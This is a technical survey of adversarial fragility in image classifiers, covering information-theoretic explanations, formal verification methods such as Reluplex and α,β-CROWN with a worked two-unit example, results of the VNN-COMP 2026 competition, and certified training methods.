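A group at the University of Iowa argues that classifiers are fragile because they compress their inputs, discarding information. The group first proposed this in *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2019). *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024), accepted for ICLR 2026, applies the explanation to specific networks. It compares the smallest change that fools a network with the smallest change that fools the best possible classifier.

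The simplest theorem from Gao and colleagues uses $d$ random points in $d$ dimensions, each with its own label. The points are about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest stored point withstands any change up to about half that distance. They compare it with a linear network that outputs exactly 1 for the right label and 0 for all others. The network's weights for each label must give zero for the other $d-1$ points, which leaves only one possible direction for those weights. The label's own point has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$ but typically extends only about one unit in that direction, so an attacker can cancel that unit without changing the rest of the point. With 10,000 dimensions, the nearest-point classifier withstands a change of about 70 units, while a change of a few units fools the network.

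Gao and colleagues extend the argument to nonlinear networks using the angle $\theta$ between the network's gradient and the line from an image to the nearest image of another class. If the gradient stays roughly the same size, an attack that follows the gradient needs to move only about $\cos\theta$ times as far as one that follows the line. This angle plays much the same role as the tilt that Tanay and Griffin described in 2016, so the new account seems closer to theirs than its name suggests.

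The evidence is stronger for the simple networks than for practical ones. In 12 dimensions, 20 of 50 trained linear networks classified every training point correctly, and 18 of those behaved as the theory assumes. On average, they withstood 36% of the change the ideal classifier could take, close to the predicted 33%. On ImageNet, Gao and colleagues tested four photographs of English springers, each paired with the closest photograph of an Afghan hound. Nobody knows the ideal classifier for photographs, so they used half the distance between the two photographs as a crude substitute for the change it could take. Their attacks needed changes of about 6–7% of that half-distance, and the theory predicted 3.5–8.1%.

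Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the theory still needs extending to more general data, networks and training methods, so "root cause" is too strong a term. They also dispute Ilyas's account, arguing that a fragile feature may be a compressed part of a robust one, so removing it from the data could discard something a robust classifier needs.

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) examines networks that are compressible in another sense, meaning that their structure lets engineers make them smaller. It found that this property can create a few highly sensitive directions that an attacker can use, even after adversarial training.

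### Tests that separate the accounts

Changing the content of training images without changing their size can make a network less fragile, which would not be expected if high dimension alone caused the fragility. Ilyas and colleagues built training images that mainly contained the features used by an adversarially trained network. To make each one, they altered an unrelated picture until that network's last hidden layer responded almost as it did to the original image. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a partly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, a network trained this way had 42.2% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on the original images.

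The new network, however, was much less robust than the adversarially trained network used to make its images. At 8/255 its accuracy was 2.0%, against 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. If the data were the whole cause, the two should have been equally robust. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Gao and colleagues, 2023) cites similar failures as evidence that fragility does not come purely from data. Crawford and colleagues found that most successful attacks at 8/255 also affected other copies of the network, so the attacks were not bugs. They concluded that ordinary training had built new fragile features out of the robust images. Both explanations imply that the training method matters as well as the data.

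Another test of whether bugs and fragile features have the same cause used sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low even when its parameters change slightly. At 1/255, it raised accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of bugs among successful attacks from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average $L_\infty$ change needed to alter the features stayed at 0.013, while adversarial training raised it to 0.051. Sharpness-aware minimisation therefore reduced bugs without making the features less fragile, which is good evidence that the two have different causes.

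### What people see in the perturbations

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to people. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, found recognisable shapes in perturbations after reducing the noise. For each photograph, they averaged the perturbations from attacks on 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph per network. The result often looked like a negative of the photographed object, such as the outline of a shark. People who saw only the averaged perturbations picked the right object from 20 choices 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

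These shapes also caused much of the loss in accuracy. Applying only the part of the perturbation inside the object's outline cut the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 32–37%, while applying only the part outside left it at 61–69%. But averaging keeps what the networks have in common and removes what is specific to each one. When given perturbations made against a single model, a separate network identified the objects with only about 5% accuracy. The recognisable shapes therefore help explain attacks that transfer between networks, but explain less about attacks that closely fit one network.

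Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether perturbations can mislead people, which is different from people seeing a shape in an enlarged perturbation. They made the perturbations against several networks at once, each with an added layer imitating the retina. According to Menn and colleagues, people who saw the altered images for only 60–70 milliseconds were about 10% less accurate. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that such a brief view leaves the brain little time to correct its first impression, so it works more like an ordinary image network.

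In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even when the photograph showed something else. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on the 0–255 scale. A slight preference in a forced choice is a much weaker effect than a network's confident mistake, and people had no reason to think the photograph showed a cat. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that the patterns mean nothing to people, and it suggests that human vision responds weakly to some of the features that networks use.

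## Proving that no small change alters the output: verification, 2010–2026

A classifier that withstands every attack tried on it may still have undiscovered adversarial examples, as did the defences broken in 2018. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a property such as "the label stays the same", and looks for either a proof that the property holds for every input in the set or a counterexample.

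A network small enough to check by hand shows the difference. It has two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + 1.3$$

Suppose $y$ is the correct class's score minus the only other class's score, so the label is right as long as $y$ is positive. At the input (1, 0), $y$ is 1.3. An attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.6 can choose any $x_1$ from 0.4 to 1.6 and any $x_2$ from −0.6 to 0.6. The slope of $y$ at (1, 0) is 0 for $x_1$ and −2 for $x_2$, so FGSM raises $x_2$ to 0.6 and leaves $x_1$ unchanged. That lowers $y$ to 0.1, and more gradient steps don't lower it further.

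The failed attack doesn't rule out a worse point elsewhere in the square. In this example there is none, so 0.1 is the true minimum. One can confirm this by checking every combination of positive and negative inputs to the ReLUs. Two units have at most four combinations, but 300 units could have $2^{300}$.

### The first verifiers

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella were verifying neural networks in 2010, three years before Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples in image classifiers. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), they replaced the smooth curves in a network with straight segments and passed the result to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. If the solver found a counterexample that didn't work on the real network, they refined the segments and tried again. The method could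 handle at most 20 hidden units.

Adversarial examples gave researchers a new property to verify, that every image near a given one gets the same label. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues replaced the infinitely many nearby images with a finite set of points and checked the labels of those, working through the network layer by layer. Katz and colleagues objected that such a proof assumes nothing unusual happens between the points. Another group avoided this problem by considering only neighbourhoods so small that no ReLU's input changes sign. Within such a neighbourhood the network is a weighted sum, and linear programming, a standard method for optimising weighted sums, finds the worst input quickly. In the two-unit network this works for budgets up to 0.5, but not for 0.6.

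### Why no known method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete by showing that a network can encode 3-SAT problems. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and solving it means deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. No known method solves all such problems quickly.

The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and it computes "not c" as $1 - c$. For a clause whose three options have the values $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, a single ReLU gives

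$$1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

which is 1 if at least one option is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all $n$ clauses. Its output can reach $n$ only if some choice of values makes every clause true, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle.

The construction also has to exclude inputs between 0 and 1. The extra units that Katz and colleagues published for this don't work, because an input of 0.5 also passes their test. An easy repair is to compute $|x - \tfrac{1}{2}|$ with two ReLUs and require the result to be $\tfrac{1}{2}$, which leaves only 0 and 1.

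The theorem concerns the hardest networks, and a verifier may still be quick on many of the networks that people use.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues built their verifier, Reluplex, on the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear equations with limits on each variable. Simplex starts with values that break some of the limits and corrects them one by one. Reluplex gives every ReLU unit separate variables for its input and output, and temporarily allows values that don't match the ReLU function. An input of −0.2 should give an output of 0, so if the output variable is 0.5, the program treats the mismatch as another error to correct.

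If the same unit needs repair five times, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases. In one, the unit's input is positive and passes through unchanged, and in the other the output is zero. Assuming either case narrows the possible values of other variables, which may determine which case applies to other units. In the experiments, splitting on about 10% of the units often determined the case for all the rest.

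Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft hardware had enough memory. Its developers therefore trained 45 networks, totaling less than 3 megabytes, to replace the table. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which network to use. Every network has 300 ReLU units in six layers.

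Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can't rule out a bad advisory for some untested combination of inputs. The table shows some of the properties that Katz and colleagues tried to prove, with the total time for all the networks in each row.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 41 | Proved | 110 hours |
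| The same property | 4 | Ran out of time | – |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (first version) | 42 | Proved | 7.8 hours |
| The same, in a second set of situations with the intruder directly ahead | 42 | Proved | 3.5 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time | – |
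| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11.1 hours |

The counterexample was an input for which the network's output differed from that of the original table. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored option when the intruder is distant and slow, failed on 35 networks. The property was too strict, since this behaviour is acceptable in networks that are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

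Katz and colleagues also checked whether small changes to the inputs could alter one network's advice. For one of the five inputs they tried, the proof took 6 seconds when changes of up to 0.01 were allowed and about four hours when the limit was 0.1. Allowing larger changes leaves more units that could be either active or inactive, so the proof has to cover more cases.

Reluplex was a large advance on general-purpose solvers. It answered each of eight simpler questions about the same networks in 2 to 93 seconds, while the best of five other solvers answered only three of them within four hours. But 300 units is very few for an image-recognition network.

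### Passing limits through the network

Bound propagation is much faster because it does not find the exact worst case. In its simplest form, it computes the lowest and highest values each unit could have, one layer at a time.

In the two-unit network, $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −0.2 and 2.2, and so does $x_1 + x_2$. Each ReLU's output therefore lies between 0 and 2.2. The lowest conceivable output of the network combines the lowest value of the difference unit with the highest value of the sum unit:

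$$y \ge 0 - 2.2 + 1.3 = -0.9$$

A lower bound of −0.9 doesn't prove that the output stays positive, even though its true minimum is 0.1. Interval bounds ignore that both units depend on the same inputs, so they combine extremes that can't occur together. The sum unit reaches 2.2 only at (1.6, 0.6), where the difference unit outputs 1, not 0. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives an even looser bound here. In $L_\infty$ the product is 4, so the guaranteed minimum is $1.3 - 4 \times 0.6 = -1.1$.

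Such a method is sound, meaning it never accepts a false property, because its lower bound is never above the true minimum. It isn't complete, because it may fail to reach a decision no matter how long it runs.

### Straight lines around a ReLU

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, presented a method called CROWN that keeps track of how the units depend on the inputs. Suppose that a ReLU's input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l$ and $u$ have the same sign, the ReLU either passes $z$ on or outputs zero, and no approximation is necessary. Otherwise the unit is unstable, and CROWN encloses it between two straight lines:

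$$a z \ \le\ \text{ReLU}(z) \ \le\ \frac{u}{u - l}\,(z - l), \qquad 0 \le a \le 1$$

Both units in the example are unstable, with $l = -0.2$ and $u = 2.2$, so the upper line has a slope of 11/12. To find a lower bound for $y$, the program uses the lower line for the difference unit, which raises $y$, and the upper line for the sum unit, which reduces it:

$$y \ \ge\ a(x_1 - x_2) - \tfrac{11}{12}(x_1 + x_2 + 0.2) + 1.3$$

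The terms in $x_1$ now partly cancel, as they do in the real network. In a deeper network, CROWN works back from the output to the inputs, replacing each layer with straight lines. This requires $l$ and $u$ for every unit in the inner layers, which CROWN finds first by treating each unit in turn as an output.

Any $a$ from 0 to 1 gives a valid line. CROWN uses 1 if $u$ is at least as large as $|l|$ and 0 otherwise, which leaves the smallest possible area between the lower line and the ReLU. Here the rule gives $a = 1$:

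$$y \ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{12}x_1 - \tfrac{23}{12}x_2 + \tfrac{67}{60}$$

The right-hand side is lowest at (0.4, 0.6), where it equals 0. This lower bound is far better than −0.9, but not quite enough to prove that $y$ is positive.

CROWN took about a minute on a single processor core for a network of over 10,000 units. It also worked for networks with smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. It could certify changes up to 26% larger than an earlier method, Fast-Lin, could, but these were still very small. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the average certified $L_\infty$ change was 0.0017, less than half of one brightness level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The figure may be low because the network was fragile as well as because the bounds were loose.

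### Choosing the slopes

Fast-Lin always gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. In the two-unit network that means $a = 11/12$, which removes $x_1$ from the bound altogether:

$$y \ \ge\ -\tfrac{22}{12}x_2 + \tfrac{67}{60} \ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{60} \approx 0.017$$

This proves that $y$ is positive and that no attack within the budget can succeed. The older rule works better than CROWN's here, although CROWN did better on the networks that Zhang and colleagues tested. A line that fits one unit closely may not be the best one for the whole network.

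In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) treat the lower slope of every unstable unit as an adjustable number and use gradients to raise the final bound. This method is now known as α-CROWN. The optimization can stop at any point without risking a false proof, because every slope from 0 to 1 is valid. In the example, the bound is $a - 0.9$ for slopes up to 11/12 and $0.2 - 0.2a$ for steeper ones. It therefore peaks at 11/12, and any slope strictly between 0.9 and 1 is enough for a proof.

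Linear programming with the same limits on each unit would also give 1/60. But α-CROWN can also adjust the slopes to tighten $l$ and $u$ in the inner layers, so it sometimes gives tighter bounds than linear programming in larger networks. Its calculations also resemble those of an ordinary pass through a network, which graphics processors do quickly.

### Splitting on a unit's sign

The remaining gap between 0.017 and 0.1 comes from the straight lines, and choosing better slopes can't close it. Branch and bound closes it by dividing the problem into cases and bounding each one. The proof has to succeed in every case, so the overall bound is the lowest bound among them.

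A single split on the sum unit is enough to make the bound exact. If $x_1 + x_2$ is positive, the unit outputs it unchanged. With a slope of 1 for the difference unit, the bound becomes $y \ge 1.3 - 2x_2$, which is at least 0.1. If $x_1 + x_2$ is negative, the sum unit outputs zero and $y$ is at least 1.3. The overall bound is the smaller of the two, 0.1, which is the true minimum.

The table compares the methods at a budget of 0.6 and gives the budget below which each can certify the label at (1, 0). At a budget of 0.65, an attacker can reduce $y$ to zero.

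| Method | Lower bound on $y$ | Can certify budgets below |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −0.9 | 0.325 |
| Straight lines, CROWN's slope | 0 | 0.6 |
| Straight lines, best slope | 0.017 | 0.606 |
| One split on the sum unit | 0.1 | 0.65 |

Splitting on the difference unit goes less well. Suppose that $x_1 - x_2$ is negative, so that this unit outputs zero. If the program still searches the whole square, it gets a bound of −0.9 at (1.6, 0.6), where $x_1 - x_2$ is actually positive. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) solved this problem by building the assumption into the bound. Since $x_1 - x_2$ is negative in this case, adding any positive multiple $\beta$ of it to a lower bound keeps the bound valid:

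$$y \ \ge\ -\tfrac{11}{12}(x_1 + x_2 + 0.2) + 1.3 + \beta(x_1 - x_2)$$

With $\beta = 11/12$, the bound rises from −0.9 to 0.017. The program finds good values of $\beta$ with gradients, as it does for the slopes. In the paper's experiments, optimising $\beta$ helped more than optimising the slopes. Even with the best $\beta$, splitting on the difference unit leaves the bound at 0.017 unless the program also recomputes the limits on the sum unit. Choosing the right unit to split therefore saves a verifier a lot of time. One common rule estimates how much splitting each unit would raise the bound and picks the unit with the highest estimate.

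Xu and colleagues also found that a verifier can split every unit and still not reach an answer, because some combinations of signs are impossible. In the example, the two units can't both have negative inputs, because the inputs add up to $2x_1$, which is at least 0.8. Linear programming detects the contradiction, but simple bound propagation doesn't, and in a larger network an impossible case could keep a negative bound with no units left to split. Xu's team therefore used linear programming as a check, but only where necessary. Their verifier was about 30 times as fast as a basic one that used linear programming for every case.

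The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these methods. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), it starts with optimised slopes and uses branch and bound only if those are inconclusive. It can also divide the box of inputs instead of splitting on units, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of the smaller boxes at once. Dividing the box works well when there are few inputs, but poorly for images with thousands of pixel values.

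Mixed-integer programming is another exact method. It represents each unstable ReLU's output $r$ with a switch $d$ that must be 0 or 1:

$$r \ge 0, \qquad r \ge z, \qquad r \le u\,d, \qquad r \le z - l(1 - d)$$

These conditions force $r = z$ when $d$ is 1 and $r = 0$ when $d$ is 0. A general-purpose solver then branches on the switches itself. This is slow for large networks, but α,β-CROWN still uses it for some small ones.

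### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 13 tools. In 2025, eight teams entered and one withdrew (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

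Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout scores zero. Related instances are grouped into benchmarks. The tool with the most points on a benchmark gets a score of 100, and the others get proportional scores. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances.

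α,β-CROWN came first, as it had in 2025, and solved 3,164 instances (94%). The runner-up, vibecheck, solved 3,108 (92%), well ahead of PyRAT in third place with 2,679 (79%). Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who is also one of the report's authors, created vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines most of the methods described above, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

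The table shows how many instances the two leading tools solved in some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | α,β-CROWN | vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| Sentence classifiers for chatbot safety | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 | 178 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 | 158 |
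| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 111 |
| VGG16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 16 |

In 2017, Reluplex took an average of more than two and a half hours per network to prove the property about distant intruders. In 2026, the time limit for any ACAS Xu instance was 116 seconds, and α,β-CROWN completed many of the proofs in about two seconds.

The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 was the largest network in the competition, but it had only 18 instances, and some of them let the attacker change just one pixel. The vision transformers had fewer than a thousandth as many parameters and were much harder, even at a budget of 1/255. They contain functions that are more complicated than ReLUs and harder to enclose between straight lines. The organisers of the two photograph benchmarks had also removed every image that plain CROWN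 could verify, so verifiers can settle a larger share of ordinary test images than the table suggests.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, solved 1,551 instances (46%) using only basic methods, though it ran without a graphics processor. It tries a PGD attack, then CROWN, then optimised slopes, and never splits the problem into subproblems.

Exact verification is still slow for some networks, including some trained to make proofs easier. On six such image classifiers, the verifier α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 questions unanswered after 1,000 seconds each. For the worst network, it left 14% unanswered.

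### When the verifier is wrong

A proof on paper uses exact numbers, but computers round them. Reluplex performed millions of steps with rounded numbers, because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. Most fast verifiers carry a similar risk. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding on an ordinary processor but not on a graphics processor.

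Rounding also makes some counterexamples doubtful. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two opposite answers could then both count as correct, if one tool proved the property and another found a counterexample just outside the permitted inputs. Under the 2026 rule, the input must obey its limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with fixed software. If the output violates the property without any tolerance, the counterexample stands and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output is only within 0.0001 of violating it, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but no other tool loses any. The organisers admit that their own calculation is rounded too, so borderline decisions are repeatable but not exact.

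Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming mistakes. The organisers counted 955 wrong answers from a new tool called Agate, whose developer blamed a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and α,β-CROWN had one. These totals include invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs.

False proofs are harder to catch, because the competition exposes one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for instance, searches for violations using samples and optimisation, and may report a proof if it sees none in the outputs it has checked. Its developer describes such answers as unsound. SobolBox still claimed 115 proofs on ACAS Xu without a penalty and scored 84 out of 100 there. The answers may well be right, but accepting them uses the same reasoning as trusting a defence because attacks on it have failed.

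The vision-transformer benchmark has a similar weakness. A tool called ACT got the top score by claiming to have proved all 200 instances, compared with α,β-CROWN's 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which a strong PGD attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Its 200 claims could be correct, but the competition had little way of detecting false ones.

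Two benchmarks test the verifiers themselves. SAT ReLU turns 3-SAT problems with known answers into networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does. SoundnessBench, built by the α,β-CROWN team, contains counterexamples that are hard for attacks such as PGD to find, so it is likely to expose a tool that treats a failed search as a proof. Vibecheck solved 53 of its 60 instances without an error. α,β-CROWN solved 59 but got the other one wrong, and the penalty put it behind vibecheck. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers. The organisers eventually aim to require every claimed proof to come in a form that a separate program can check.

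### What a proof covers

Even a valid proof applies only to a chosen set of inputs. In most image benchmarks, this set is a norm ball, which contains every image within a given distance of one test photograph. The proof does not cover the next photograph, or a sticker that changes a few pixels by more than that distance allows. An operator could run the verifier again on each new image, if time allowed, but would learn only whether the label is stable, not whether it is correct.

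Katz and colleagues also tried to prove that no two inputs within a given distance of each other, anywhere in the input space, produce very different outputs. This requires two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and the inputs are no longer confined to the small box that keeps most units stable. The attempt succeeded only on small networks.

Other sets of input changes are closer to what happens in the physical world. One VNN-COMP benchmark puts a second network in front of a digit classifier to generate slanted versions of each digit, so a proof covers every slant this network can produce within a chosen range. Another tests whether an indoor object classifier keeps its label when the camera moves. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 instances, but the camera movements were on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees of rotation.

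The ACAS Xu properties cover large regions of possible encounters instead of small balls, which makes them more useful to an engineer. But each property concerns a single advisory, and whether the aircraft stay apart depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them.

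## Networks built to be provable: certified training and randomised smoothing, 2018–2026

A network can withstand known attacks and still be practically impossible to verify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained an MNIST network on PGD examples, and it kept 98.97% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 0.1. Given 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier α,β-CROWN could not prove the network robust on any of the first ten images. The same happened with their adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

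Ordinary training does not limit the number of unstable ReLUs. Loose bounds on one layer widen the bounds on the next, which makes more ReLUs unstable, and branch and bound soon has too many cases to check. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) noted in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* that earlier bounds were loose on any network not trained against those same bounds. Many researchers therefore began to build networks that are easy to verify, instead of trying to verify whatever network they were given.

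### Training on an upper bound

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst input that an attack finds, but there may be a worse one. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show an image of an 8 that a small network still labelled correctly after 200 steps of PGD from each of 10 starting points. An exhaustive search within the same budget found a version that the network called a 2. The true worst-case loss lies between two quantities that a program can compute:

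$$\text{loss on the attack found} \ \le\ \text{worst-case loss} \ \le\ \text{loss computed from guaranteed bounds}$$

Certified training lowers an upper bound on a network's worst-case loss. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang argued that this is safer than minimising the loss found by an attack. Training against a weak attack may favour networks that merely defeat it, because the attack underestimates their worst-case loss. When the upper bound is loose for a network, it overestimates the loss, so certified training tends to avoid that network.

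Their own bound starts from the gradient. If $f$ is the wrong class's score minus the right one's, then for every $x'$ within an $L_\infty$ distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$,

$$f(x') \ \le\ f(x) + \varepsilon \max_{\tilde{x}} \|\nabla f(\tilde{x})\|_1$$

where $\tilde{x}$ ranges over the whole neighbourhood. FGSM uses the gradient at $x$ alone, which is why a network can fool it by curving sharply nearby. For a network with one hidden layer, Raghunathan and colleagues took the maximum over every combination of ReLU slopes from 0 to 1. That problem is itself too hard to solve exactly, so they replaced it with a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently and whose answer here is never too low. Their MNIST network had 4.2% error on clean digits, and no attack with a budget of 0.1 could raise this above 35%.

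Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, handled deeper networks by enclosing each unstable ReLU between straight lines, which turns the search for the worst output into a linear program. Solving one for every training image and every wrong class would take too long. But every linear program has a companion problem, called its dual, and any permitted solution of the dual gives a valid bound, though not always the best one. Wong and Kolter showed that a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network produces such a solution. Training can then adjust the parameters to improve the bound. Their convolutional MNIST network had a guaranteed error below 5.8% at the same budget.

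### Why the loosest bound trained best

Gowal and colleagues went back to interval bounds, the crudest method in use. The training program uses the limits on the network's outputs to form a pessimistic set of logits, with the correct class at its lowest possible value and all the others at their highest. The training loss combines the ordinary loss with the loss on these logits. Training starts with the ordinary loss and a budget of zero, then slowly raises the budget and shifts weight to the pessimistic part. The method did not work well without the gradual rise in the budget.

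The table gives certified accuracy, which Gowal and colleagues checked with an exact solver.

| Images | ε | Best earlier result | Interval-bound training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 96.3% | 97.8% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 80.7% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 21.8% | 32.0% |

Such a loose bound gives good results partly because the network changes during training to suit it. For the two-unit example network, interval bounds gave a minimum of −0.9 instead of the true 0.1, because they don't account for how the units' effects partly cancel. A network that computed $1.3 - \text{ReLU}(2x_2)$ would have the same minimum over the same square but no cancellation, so interval bounds would give exactly 0.1. Training can push a large network in this direction. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, interval bounds alone certified 31.6% of the images, and the exact solver added less than half a percentage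 point.

Interval bounds also had the advantage of speed. For a small MNIST network, one pass through the training images took 3.5 seconds with interval bounds, 8.5 seconds with PGD and two minutes with Wong and Kolter's method.

Neither point explains why tighter bounds should do worse even when there is time to use them. Melis and colleagues cite Jovanović and others, who attribute this to the optimisation. Tighter bounds can jump or change erratically as the parameters change, which makes gradients unreliable. In CROWN, for example, a slight shift in a unit's limits can switch a bounding line's slope between 0 and 1.

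Because the adapted network avoids cancellation, it can represent fewer functions. Gowal and colleagues also trained a network on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. It classified 16.0% of clean images correctly, compared with 51.2% after ordinary training, and had a certified accuracy of 6.1% at a budget of only 1/255.

### Mixing bounds with attacks

Most later methods recover some of the lost accuracy by combining the lower and upper bounds on the worst-case loss. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the loss on a PGD example and the loss from interval bounds. SABR computes interval bounds for a small box around an adversarial example instead of the whole allowed region. These losses are no longer necessarily upper bounds on the worst-case loss, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee, because a verifier checks the finished network separately.

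Melis and colleagues replaced the PGD part with distillation. An adversarially trained "teacher" network computes probabilities for the clean image, and a "student" of the same design learns to reproduce them on an attacked version. Interval bounds keep the student's robustness provable. The table shows their results.

| Images | ε | Teacher, clean | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, clean | Student, AutoAttack | Student, certified |
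|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.4% | 93.8% | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.6% | 42.0% | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 46.8% | 33.2% | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

Certified accuracy at small perturbation budgets has improved substantially since 2018, when the original interval-bound training achieved about 50% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Accuracy at 8/255 has barely improved. With better tuning, plain interval-bound training reaches 35.3% at that budget, within about half a percentage point of the newest method. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned four methods equally carefully, found broadly similar results, and concluded that progress at larger budgets has stalled.

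Kaulen and colleagues also found that the field's figures are somewhat inflated, because researchers commonly choose their training settings using the test images. Every method did worse when the settings were chosen using separate images.

In Melis and colleagues' comparison, SortNet has the highest certified accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255, at 40.4%. SortNet doesn't use ReLUs and has a built-in limit on how fast its outputs can change. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also reports that methods of this kind do better at that perturbation size.

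### What the gap means

The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench keeps 73.7% accuracy under attack at 8/255, 33 points more than SortNet's certified accuracy. This gap does not imply that undiscovered attacks could fool the RobustBench model on another third of the images, because the two figures come from different networks and the lack of a proof is not evidence of a hidden weakness.

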